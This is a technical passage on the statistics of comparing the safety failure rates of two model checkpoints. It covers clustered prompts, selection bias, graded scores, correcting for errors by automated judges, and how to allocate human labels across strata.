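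*Position* estimates those standard deviations in two steps, starting with a pilot of a few queries per question. Its queries are rewordings of each question, but the same arithmetic works for repeated responses to one wording.

A pilot this small can miss rare failures. Suppose a checkpoint fails on a prompt 10% of the time and the first step collects three responses. There is a 73% chance that none of them is a failure, in which case the prompt gets no more responses. If prompts with mixed results get many more responses, the estimated failure rate for prompts like this one averages about 2.8% instead of 10%.

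Smoothing the counts as before avoids the zeros but removes most of the difference between prompts. After three responses, the smoothed standard deviation is 0.33 for a prompt with no failures and 0.48 for one with mixed results. Drawing the same number of responses for every prompt is simpler and nearly as efficient.

Sampling one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the benchmark score, but its precision is unclear because the developer can't separate t² from w². Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose repeating a random subset of prompts. Their main example has 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and the goal is to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs. With a budget of 1,100 runs, the evaluator runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely differ, the unobserved runs are probably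 similar too, so the confidence interval can be narrower.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling runs uniformly at random, with a median reduction of 31%. They studied one model's score at a time, so a developer would have to adapt the method to estimate the difference between two checkpoints.

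### Rewordings, templates and conversations

Different prompts can also be related. A developer might ask a model to generate ten rewordings of each request, or fill the blanks in a template with different drug names. If B has become worse on one version of a prompt, it has probably become worse on the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The turns of one conversation also form a cluster, because a checkpoint that has started to give harmful advice may well continue.

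The cost of clustering depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores of two prompts in the same cluster. With g prompts per cluster, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

1 + ρ(g − 1)

For groups of students, ρ is usually between 0 and 0.20. No comparable figure exists for safety prompts. If ρ is 0.10 and the 2,000 prompts consist of 200 requests with ten rewordings each, the design effect is 1.9, and the 2,000 pairs give about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The standard error in the example then rises from 0.414 to 0.571 points, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

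Values of ρ can be higher for test questions. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for clusters, using results from Anthropic models. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. This implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

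These ratios are for single-model scores. A paired comparison removes the difficulty that a cluster poses equally to both checkpoints, so the correlation within clusters may be lower. It could still be high if a training change affected one kind of request, since B would then fail on whole clusters that A handled safely.

To calculate a clustered standard error for stratum h, the developer subtracts the stratum's average score from each paired score d, adds up the results within each cluster, and squares the totals:

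SE_h = (1/m_h) √(Σ_clusters (Σ_prompts (d − d̄_h))²)

If ten rewordings all score 1 and the average is close to zero, the ordinary formula adds about 10 to the sum and the clustered formula adds about 100. The overall variance is the sum of W_h² SE_h² over the strata if no cluster spans two of them. If one template produces prompts in several strata, the developer multiplies each deviation by W_h/m_h and sums the products across strata before squaring. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes clustered standard errors for paired results.

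The same formula works for repeated responses if each prompt counts as a cluster, although averaging the responses to each prompt first is simpler. *Position* instead uses a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random from the test set, keeps all the wordings of each question together, and measures how much the average changes from draw to draw. Neither method is reliable for a stratum with few clusters. Copas and Hooper suggest a minimum of about ten clusters in each arm of a trial.

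Clustering also affects the allocation if it is stronger in some strata than in others. Suppose only the copyright prompts come in groups of ten rewordings, with a ρ of 0.30. Their design effect is 3.7, so the original allocation now has a standard error of 0.530 points, not the 0.414 given by the ordinary formula. Multiplying T_h² by the design effect before applying Neyman's rule raises the copyright stratum from 470 prompts to 744, but the standard error only falls to 0.504 points. Writing 470 unrelated copyright requests would bring it back to 0.414, so new requests, if the developer can get them, reduce the error much more than reallocating rewordings does.

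Rewordings are still useful, because one wording may not be typical. *Position* tested seven small models on eight tasks and compared accuracy on the original wording with the average over 20 variations. The gap reached 15 points in some cases. If one team or one program writes every prompt in the same style, the whole test set is in effect a single cluster. The resulting error doesn't shrink as the set grows, and no standard error calculated from that set will include it.

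### Prompts chosen because A failed on them

Developers often keep the prompts that an old checkpoint failed on and use them to test the next one. This is a sensible way to check whether training fixed known problems, but it biases the estimate of D in B's favor.

In the running example, A fails on 40% of copyright requests and both checkpoints fail on 35%. If the developer keeps only the prompts that A failed on, B fails on 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, of them. A's recorded failure rate on them is 100% by construction. B therefore looks 12.5 points better, although it is 10 points worse. In the other two strata, B looks 20 points better. Weighting the strata as before gives a difference of −19.3 points instead of the true +2.7.

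Part of this bias is regression to the mean. A prompt that A fails on half the time enters the set only if A happened to fail when the developer tested it. Suppose A would fail on 79% of the selected copyright prompts if it answered them again. An exact copy of A would then seem to have improved by 21 percentage points.

New responses from both checkpoints remove this part of the bias. B's failure rate on the selected prompts is now about 9 points higher than A's, which correctly shows that B is worse on them. But these prompts still don't represent all copyright requests. A prompt's chance of entering the set was proportional to A's probability of failing on it, so prompts that A never fails on are missing. The developer can't find new failures on those prompts by collecting more responses to the selected ones.

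The old failures are still useful if they came from a random sample and the developer also kept the prompts that A handled safely. The two groups can then serve as separate strata, with weights equal to their shares of that sample. For copyright requests, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. B fails on 87.5% of the prompts that A failed on and 25% of those it handled safely, so the estimated difference is

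0.40 × (0.875 − 1) + 0.60 × (0.25 − 0) = 0.10

This is the true increase of 10 points, and only B has to generate new responses. Under Neyman's rule, about a third of the copyright prompts should come from A's past failures. For plainly harmful requests, where A fails only 1% of the time, the share is about 4%.

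## When the failure label comes from an imperfect judge

The variance formulas so far assume that each response has a correct yes/no label. Many responses fall between refusal and compliance, so the developer has to decide which of these count as failures. Even then, the judge mislabels some responses, and its errors can change both the best allocation and the estimated difference.

### Partial compliance and graded scores

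A response may open with a refusal and then give half of the instructions. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, scores compliance from 1 to 5 because a yes/no label can't separate a full refusal from a general explanation without actionable detail. It sets the threshold for failure at 4. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which examines how often safety judges are wrong, also uses a scale from 1 to 5 but counts a 3, partial compliance, as harmful.

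This cutoff can determine which checkpoint looks safer. Suppose training makes B fully comply with fewer copyright requests than A but partially answer more of them. The shares below are invented.

| Score on copyright requests | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, refusal | 45% | 40% |
| 2, indirect refusal | 15% | 10% |
| 3, partial compliance | 10% | 25% |
| 4, compliance with reservations | 10% | 10% |
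| 5, full compliance | 20% | 15% |
| Failure rate with a cutoff of 3 | 40% | 50% |
| Failure rate with a cutoff of 4 | 30% | 25% |

B is 10 points worse than A with a cutoff of 3 and 5 points better with a cutoff of 4. If the developer spaces the five levels evenly from 0 to 1, the average scores are nearly equal, at 0.363 and 0.375. A larger sample would only make the estimate of each difference more precise.

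*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it still counts. The two scores carry more information about a response than the final verdict does, but reviewers agreed on them less. When nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses, their reliability was 0.88 for the verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores.

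A developer can also skip the cutoff and compare average harm scores, because Neyman allocation doesn't require a yes/no outcome. S_h becomes the standard deviation of the scores in a stratum, and T_h the standard deviation of B's score minus A's on the same prompt. The shortcut √(p(1 − p)) no longer applies, so the developer has to estimate both standard deviations directly. If scores run from 0 to 1, using the mean score as p in the shortcut gives an upper limit on S_h, which S_h reaches only if every score is 0 or 1. In the table, A's standard deviation is 0.40 for the graded scores and 0.49 for the yes/no label with a cutoff of 3.

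Graded scores can reveal variation that a yes/no label hides. In a test of AI agents that use tools, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found that one defense reduced the yes/no attack success rate to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4 on a severity scale. With yes/no labels, a stratum like this would have an estimated standard deviation of zero and get no more prompts. But graded scores may also send prompts to strata where the only variation is between blunt and polite refusals.

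The score assigned to each level also matters. Suppose nine responses in a thousand are ordinary failures with a score of 1, and one in a thousand is a catastrophic failure with a score of 100. The catastrophic failures account for about 99.9% of the variance, but a pilot of a few hundred responses will usually contain none of them.

### From the true failure rate to the judged one

Once the developer has settled on a yes/no standard, the judge still has to apply it. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true failures that it labels as failures, and f its false positive rate, the share of safe responses that it labels as failures. If a checkpoint's true failure rate is p, the judged rate is

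p* = s p + f (1 − p) = f + (s − f) p

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 for every kind of response. The running example then looks like this:

| Stratum | A, true | A, judged | B, true | B, judged | Std. dev. of A's label, true | Std. dev. of A's label, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 1% | 5.85% | 2% | 6.70% | 0.099 | 0.235 |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 13.5% | 15% | 17.75% | 0.300 | 0.342 |
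| Copyright | 40% | 39.0% | 50% | 47.5% | 0.490 | 0.488 |

False alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of one third. Below that, the judged rate is too high, and it is far too high when failures are rare. On plainly harmful requests, 85% of the responses from A that the judge flags are safe, because A gives 99 safe responses for every failure.

### Judge noise and the allocation

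The judge's errors make a safe stratum look much more variable than it is. With true labels, Neyman allocation for checkpoint A alone gives 39% of the sample to plainly harmful requests, 34% to ambiguous ones and 27% to copyright requests. With judged labels, the shares are 58%, 24% and 17%.

The effect is larger for pairs. Assume that the judge's errors on A's response are independent of its errors on B's response to the same prompt. For plainly harmful requests, judged discordant pairs then come from three sources:

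- Neither checkpoint fails on 97.8% of prompts, and the judge flags exactly one of the two safe responses in 9.5% of these cases. This adds 9.3 percentage points.
- Exactly one checkpoint fails on 1.4% of prompts, and the labels differ in 86% of these cases, which adds 1.2 points.
- Both checkpoints fail on 0.8% of prompts, and the judge misses exactly one of the failures in 18% of these cases, which adds 0.1 points.

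The judged discordance is therefore 10.6% instead of 1.4%, and nearly nine in ten of the judged discordant pairs consist of two safe responses.

| Stratum | True discordance | Judged discordance | Pairs, by true labels | Pairs, by judged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 1.4% | 10.6% | 891 | 1,260 |
| Ambiguous | 9.0% | 17.1% | 639 | 453 |
| Copyright | 20.0% | 27.8% | 470 | 287 |

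If the developer will only ever have judged labels, the allocation in the last column is the right one. Judge noise in a stratum with 70% of the weight adds noise to the estimate, and sampling more pairs there averages it out. But Neyman allocation now gains very little over proportional allocation, whose variance is only 3% above the minimum with judged labels, compared with 35% when the labels are correct. If people later relabel every response, the allocation based on judged labels has a variance 15% above the minimum.

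Judge noise also makes the test much weaker. The judge's labels give an expected difference of 2.3 percentage points with a standard error of 0.81, while correct labels would give 2.7 with a standard error of 0.41. In this example, 2,000 judged pairs give the test about as much power as 380 correctly labeled ones.

The judge's errors on the two checkpoints may not be independent, which would help here. If its errors depend on the subject of the prompt, so that two safe responses to the same prompt always get the same label, the judged discordance on plainly harmful requests falls to about 1.3%. Pairing then cancels most of the false alarms, which isn't possible when each checkpoint gets different prompts.

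Language model judges may also give different scores when asked twice about the same response. In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide a fixed number of judge queries among responses, giving more to those whose scores vary more. Their error bound corresponds to dividing queries in proportion to the variance of the scores. Neyman's rule uses the standard deviation instead, because it minimizes the error of an average, while they want to limit the largest error on any one response. Repeated queries reduce the randomness in the scores but don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

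### Equal error rates shrink the difference

If the judge has the same error rates for both checkpoints, f cancels when the developer subtracts A's judged rate from B's:

p*_B − p*_A = (s − f)(p_B − p_A)

The factor s − f is called Youden's J. It is 0.85 in the example, so the true difference of 2.7 points shrinks to a measured difference of 2.3. A lower J shrinks the difference more, but the sign stays the same as long as J is positive.

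Error rates that vary by stratum are more troublesome, because the judged difference becomes

D* = Σ W_h (s_h − f_h)(p_hB − p_hA)

The judge's errors in effect change the developer's weights. Suppose B never fails on plainly harmful requests, matches A on ambiguous ones, and has a failure rate 10 percentage points higher than A's on copyright requests. B's overall failure rate is then 0.3 points higher than A's. If J is 0.85 for plainly harmful requests but only 0.40 for copyright requests, where failures are harder to recognize, B's overall failure rate appears 0.2 points lower than A's.

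Variation of this size is realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 attempts to jailbreak frontier models. The judge missed 33% of the true failures in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, with no false positives in either. These figures give a J of 0.67 for biology and 0.89 for cybersecurity. They don't carry over directly to a random sample, because for two of the four models the researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses.

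Judge errors affect graded scores in a similar way. If a judge scores every response too high by the same amount, the difference between the checkpoints doesn't change. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale shrinks the difference, and one that favors a particular model shifts it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated all of these errors and found that uncorrected tests could produce many false positives.

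### Judge errors that differ between checkpoints

Suppose neither checkpoint ever fails, but the judge flags 5% of A's safe responses and 7% of B's. The judged difference is two points, although the true difference is zero. With 2,000 pairs and independent errors, the standard error is 0.75 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points and excludes zero. With 20,000 pairs, it runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 points. A larger budget makes the developer more confident in a difference that doesn't exist, and no allocation across strata removes this bias.

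In the running example, the same gap in false positive rates would raise the judged difference from 2.3 to 4.1 points. If the judge instead flagged 7% of A's safe responses and 5% of B's, the judged difference would drop to 0.4 points, and the developer would probably miss a real regression.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the judge's bias for one condition as

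b = f (1 − p) − (1 − s) p

The error in a judged difference is b for one condition minus b for the other. The judge's overall accuracy does not appear in this formula. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected judged rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed failures on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

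Training can easily change the style of a checkpoint's safe responses, and therefore the judge's false positive rate. This may have happened with Fable 5.1's detailed but discouraging answers about drugs. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges often mistook one characteristic safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a failure, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Crayton measured how a judge's error rate varies across prompts rather than checkpoints. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automated scorer decided whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a sample of 288 responses, the scorer had a high F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) of 0.916 out of 1, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting. Each condition had only 20 to 38 negative responses, so this spread could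 be due to chance.

The paired results are stronger. On 300 matched cases, the estimated effect of a more insistent prompt was 9.3 points with the scorer and 2.3 points with the reference labels. The difference of 7.0 points had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. The reference labels came from another language model, so this difference measures disagreement between two automated raters, not the scorer's error relative to the truth.

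Among the frontier models that Timm and colleagues tested, the judge's false positive rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with overlapping intervals. They argue that judge errors do not affect their comparison of models. This argument is reasonable when one model has hundreds of jailbreaks and another has none, but errors of this size could easily account for a gap of two percentage points.

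The relabeling also shows that human reference labels can be unstable. Human labelers first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as failures, none of which the judge had flagged. In a second, blind review, people reclassified all five as safe. The reviewers looked only at cases where the judge and the first label disagreed, so they could not find failures that both had missed.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 7%, the developer would need people to check about 2,200 safe responses from each checkpoint. Switching judges between tests can distort the comparison far more than a difference of that size. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges gave DeepSeek-7B attack success rates that differed by about 30%, and the gap was similar for Qwen3-8B.

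### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic evidence. It ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and compared four published safety judges with human labels. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above 50%.

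The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. When the harmful request was sent undisguised, one judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Some requests were also much harder to judge than others, and keeping only the 41 easiest raised the average accuracy to 70%. Agreement between judges did not reliably indicate a correct label, since on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong one.

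These figures do not describe an ordinary safety test, because people labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The harmless responses in the sample were therefore all false positives from StrongREJECT, and it is not surprising that other judges misclassified them too. The sample largely lacked plain refusals, which make up most of the safe responses in an ordinary test, and failures that StrongREJECT had overlooked. The study therefore can't provide the sensitivity or false positive rate that the formulas here require, but it does show that judge accuracy on difficult responses changes with the model being tested, which distorts a comparison.

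Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is right, because the researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and got another 4,272 from a labeling service. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total and the paper notes that higher harm scores were less common. The average accuracy before easy requests were selected is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

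If 22% is correct, more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. That alone doesn't make it a bad judge. The invented judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate has an even larger share of false alarms among its flags on A's responses to plainly harmful requests, because failures there are rare.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In its main example, the correction moved an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, from the highest success rate to the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but ignores missed failures. A developer also can't reuse A's precision for B, because precision depends on the failure rate. For plainly harmful requests, precision is 15% for A and 27% for B, although the judge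 has the same error rates for both. Applying A's 15% to B would give an estimated difference of about 0.1 points in that stratum, when the true difference is one point.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the judged rate for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p̂ = (p̂* − f) / (s − f)

For A's plainly harmful requests, (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 recovers the true 1%. The result is very sensitive to f when failures are rare. If the developer believes f is 0.04, the corrected rate is 2.2%, and if they believe it is 0.06, the corrected rate is slightly negative.

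On human-labeled jailbreak responses, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but the benchmark's reported unsafe rates were 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. Correcting the reported rates for those errors would give negative failure rates, which are impossible, so the error rates from the labeled responses evidently do not apply to the benchmark's responses as a whole. Maple and colleagues caution that judge error may vary between systems and may not cancel out in every comparison.

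Because s and f are never known exactly, the developer has to estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of responses with both human and judge labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. With n judged responses in the test, and m₀ safe responses and m₁ failures in the calibration sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

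[ p*(1 − p*)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration group so that a judge with no observed errors doesn't appear perfect, and they shift the center of the interval slightly. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

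Suppose the judge labels 1,260 of A's responses to plainly harmful requests, and the calibration sample has 100 safe responses and 100 failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the standard error of the corrected rate is 2.7 percentage points. About 91% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate, and almost none comes from uncertainty about its sensitivity.

The calibration sample should therefore contain many more safe responses than failures. The best split is another case of Neyman allocation. The two strata are safe responses and failures, their weights are 1 − p and p, and the outcome is the judge's label:

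m₀ / m₁ = (1 − p)√(f(1 − f)) / (p√(s(1 − s)))

In the example, the optimal ratio is about 72 safe responses for every failure. Lee and colleagues propose a simpler rule, which estimates the error rates from a pilot of, say, ten responses of each type and uses the judged failure rate in place of the unknown true one. With a judged rate of 5.85% instead of 1%, the rule gives a ratio of about 11 to 1. This is far from the optimum, but with 200 calibration responses it raises this part of the variance by only about 6%, while an equal split nearly doubles it. It also provides about 16 failures for estimating sensitivity, compared with three under the exact formula.

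The correction works even if failures are more common in the calibration sample than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates on failures and on safe responses are the same in both. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in response length, style or prompt type may break this assumption.

Even when a correction for the judge's errors works well, the human labels it requires may give a more precise estimate on their own. Two hundred random responses with human labels estimate A's failure rate on plainly harmful requests with a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. If the developer uses 200 human labels only to calibrate the judge, the standard error is at least 1.8 points, however many responses the judge labels. Lee and colleagues found the same disadvantage for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, although a judge did better than human labels alone on an easier benchmark.

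### A separate correction for each checkpoint and stratum

When error rates vary, the developer can correct each checkpoint in each stratum before combining the results:

D̂ = Σ W_h [ (p̂*_hB − f_hB)/(s_hB − f_hB) − (p̂*_hA − f_hA)/(s_hA − f_hA) ]

With three strata and two checkpoints, this requires 12 error rates. Suppose the developer calibrates the judge in each of the six cells with 200 safe responses and 50 failures, or 1,500 human labels in total. With 2,000 judged pairs, the standard error of D̂ is about 2.1 points, so the test would usually miss the true difference of 2.7 points.

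If the developer pools the same 1,500 labels and assumes equal error rates everywhere, the correction divides the judged difference by J, and the standard error is about 0.96 points. But if the false positive rate is 5% for A and 7% for B, the pooled correction leaves a bias of about 2.1 points. In this example, the developer has to trade bias against standard error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can fail badly. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

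| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

Dividing by a positive J cannot change the sign of the raw difference, so the shared correction kept the wrong sign and made the difference larger. The intervals from the separate corrections included the true difference, but they were so wide that they ruled out almost nothing. They were wide because the correction divides by J, which for Gemma's answers was only 0.09 with the first judge and 0.18 with the second.

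Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before using a shared correction. A small difference does not make the correction safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

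Crayton also tried correcting the scorer separately for each way of prompting, using 48 reference labels for each. For one comparison, the correction changed the estimated difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the reference labels gave 7.0. The corrected estimate's interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, which Crayton concluded was too wide to use. He recommends getting reference labels for both sides of the comparison on the same cases, which measures the error in the difference directly.

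## How to spend human labels alongside an automated judge

Crayton advises getting human or other reference labels on the same cases, which suggests another way to correct a judge, one that doesn't require estimating its error rates. Suppose the judge can label any number of checkpoint A's responses, but people can label only 500. The budget to divide among the strata is then those 500 human labels, which we treat as correct.

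### Adding a correction to the judge's average

Let y be the human label for a response and z the judge's label, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The correction y − z is 1 if the judge missed a failure, −1 if it raised a false alarm and 0 if the labels agree. In each stratum, the developer averages z over every response and adds the average correction from a random sample that people also labeled:

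p̂_h = mean of z over all responses + mean of (y − z) over the human-labeled sample

Suppose the judge flags 39% of A's copyright responses as failures. People check a random sample of 100 from all of A's copyright responses, flagged or not, and find four missed failures and three false alarms. The average correction is (4 − 3)/100, or one percentage point, so the estimated failure rate is 40%.

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in *Science*. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) notes that an equivalent method from 2018 improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of that time.

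The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the human-labeled sample comes from the same responses as the judge's average, but a bad judge makes it less precise. It also stays unbiased when the judge's error rates differ between strata or checkpoints, whereas the pooled Rogan–Gladen correction requires them to be the same.

### Where the judge helps and where it hurts

If the judge labels so many responses that its own average has almost no sampling error, the stratum's variance is the variance of the correction divided by the number of human labels. For a judge with sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the variance of one correction is

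p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f − [p(1 − s) − (1 − p)f]²

The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. On copyright requests, the variance falls from 0.24 for the human label to 0.07 for the correction, so one human label used to correct the judge gives as much precision as more than three used alone.

On plainly harmful requests, the judge makes the estimate worse. The correction has a standard deviation of 0.219, compared with 0.099 for the human label itself. In 1,000 responses, A fails about 10 times and the judge wrongly flags about 50 responses. People have to estimate how common these false alarms are to subtract them, which is harder than estimating the failure rate directly.

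The solution is to give the judge less influence by multiplying its labels by a coefficient λ:

p̂_h = λ × (mean of z over all responses) + mean of (y − λz) over the human-labeled sample

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, and the variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(y, z) / Var(z)

For a yes/no judge, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged responses minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. On plainly harmful requests, 15.4% of flagged responses and 0.1% of unflagged ones are failures, so λ should be about 0.15. This makes the variance 13% lower than with human labels alone. In general, the proportional reduction in variance equals the squared correlation between the human labels and the judge's outputs.

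| Stratum | Best λ | Variance of human label | Variance of y − z | Variance of y − λz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.15 | 0.0099 | 0.0481 | 0.0086 |
| Ambiguous | 0.66 | 0.0900 | 0.0538 | 0.0399 |
| Copyright | 0.86 | 0.2400 | 0.0699 | 0.0651 |

A single λ for the whole test would be wrong for at least two of these strata. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate λ for each stratum. Its example is a judge that can tell whether an answer about the capital of France is right but is poor at judging answers about the best way to cook a hamburger.

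### Allocating the human labels

Neyman's rule still applies, so the human labels should go to each stratum in proportion to W_h times the standard deviation of y − λz.

Without a judge, Neyman allocation assigns 195 of the 500 human labels to plainly harmful requests, 168 to ambiguous ones and 137 to copyright requests. With the judge and the best λ, it assigns 249, 153 and 98. Copyright requests get fewer human labels because the judge is most informative there. The next table gives the standard error of A's failure rate in percentage points.

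| Use of the judge | Proportional allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.799 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 1.014 | 1.013 |
| Best λ in each stratum | 0.641 | 0.583 |

Under either allocation, the full correction is worse than using no judge. With the best λ and Neyman allocation, 500 human labels give the same precision as about 940 would without the judge. A developer who can't estimate λ well could ignore the judge on plainly harmful requests and use the full correction in the other two strata, which gives a standard error of 0.637 points.

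Neyman allocation matters less when the judge is used, because the judge removes most of the variation in the stratum that varied most. Proportional allocation then gives a variance 21% above the minimum, compared with 53% above the minimum for human labels alone.

These figures assume an unlimited supply of judged responses. If the judge labels only the 2,000 responses from A's original Neyman allocation, the standard error rises from 0.583 to 0.640 points. More human labels would lower it, but not below 0.399 points, which is the standard error if people label all 2,000 responses.

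### Evidence from essay grading

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* derives the same allocation for randomized trials where people must grade essays or other written work to measure a treatment's effect. A language model grades every essay, and people grade a stratified sample in each arm.

The paper's simulations covered 810 scenarios, each with 1,000 subjects in four strata. The scenarios differed in the accuracy of the automatic grades, how their errors differed between strata, and the share of work that people graded. Stratified sampling helped most when the automatic grades were too high in some strata and too low in others. Neyman allocation gave a further gain when the errors were also more variable in some strata than in others, especially when there were few human grades.

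The paper then used two sets of essays that people had already graded in full, so the true averages were known. One had 5,294 essays from a trial of a reading program for young children, and the other had 25,996 essays by older students. ChatGPT's grades had correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 with the human grades. The table shows the variance when people grade 30% of the essays, relative to grading them all.

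| Method | Reading trial | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| With ChatGPT, simple random sample | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| With ChatGPT, proportional allocation | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| With ChatGPT, Neyman allocation | 2.35 | 1.88 |

Neyman allocation lowered the variance by only about 4% and 3% compared with proportional allocation, even though it used the true standard deviations, which a real study would not have. In the reading trial, the variance of the correction ranged only from 0.56 to 0.77 across strata, so uneven sampling could help little. The paper recommends proportional allocation by default. In the running example, the variance of y − λz is more than seven times as large for copyright requests as for plainly harmful ones, so Neyman allocation lowers the variance considerably more.

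### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels if it agrees with people at least 50% of the time but its agreement rate is no higher than the score of the model it judges. If the score is the share of safe responses, the second condition means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the checkpoint has failures. Labeling more responses with the judge does not raise this limit, and no other unbiased method can exceed it with the same random samples and yes/no labels.

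The limit applies to plainly harmful requests, because the judge is wrong on 5% of responses and A fails on 1%. The actual gain there is far below the limit, with 100 human labels worth about 115. On copyright requests, the judge is wrong on 7% of responses and A fails on 40%, so the limit does not apply, and 100 human labels are worth about 370.

A judge can have a high agreement rate with people and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If a judge flagged one in a hundred responses at random, it would agree with people on 98% of A's responses to plainly harmful requests, but its labels would be useless because they would be uncorrelated with the human labels.

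In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, automated judges less than doubled the effective number of human labels, except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. The limit is higher for judges that make fewer mistakes than the model they evaluate. A judge that makes half as many can multiply the effective number of labels by up to four.

### Choosing which responses people check

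The proof assumes that people label a uniform random sample. Since the judge has already labeled every response, the developer can instead split each stratum into flagged and unflagged responses and sample the two groups at different rates. The estimate is then an ordinary stratified average of human labels, which needs no λ.

With proportional allocation, this split gives a standard error of 0.641 points, the same as the best λ, because both methods use the same information. Neyman allocation across the six groups lowers the standard error to 0.416 points, so 500 human labels give the same precision as about 1,850 without a judge.

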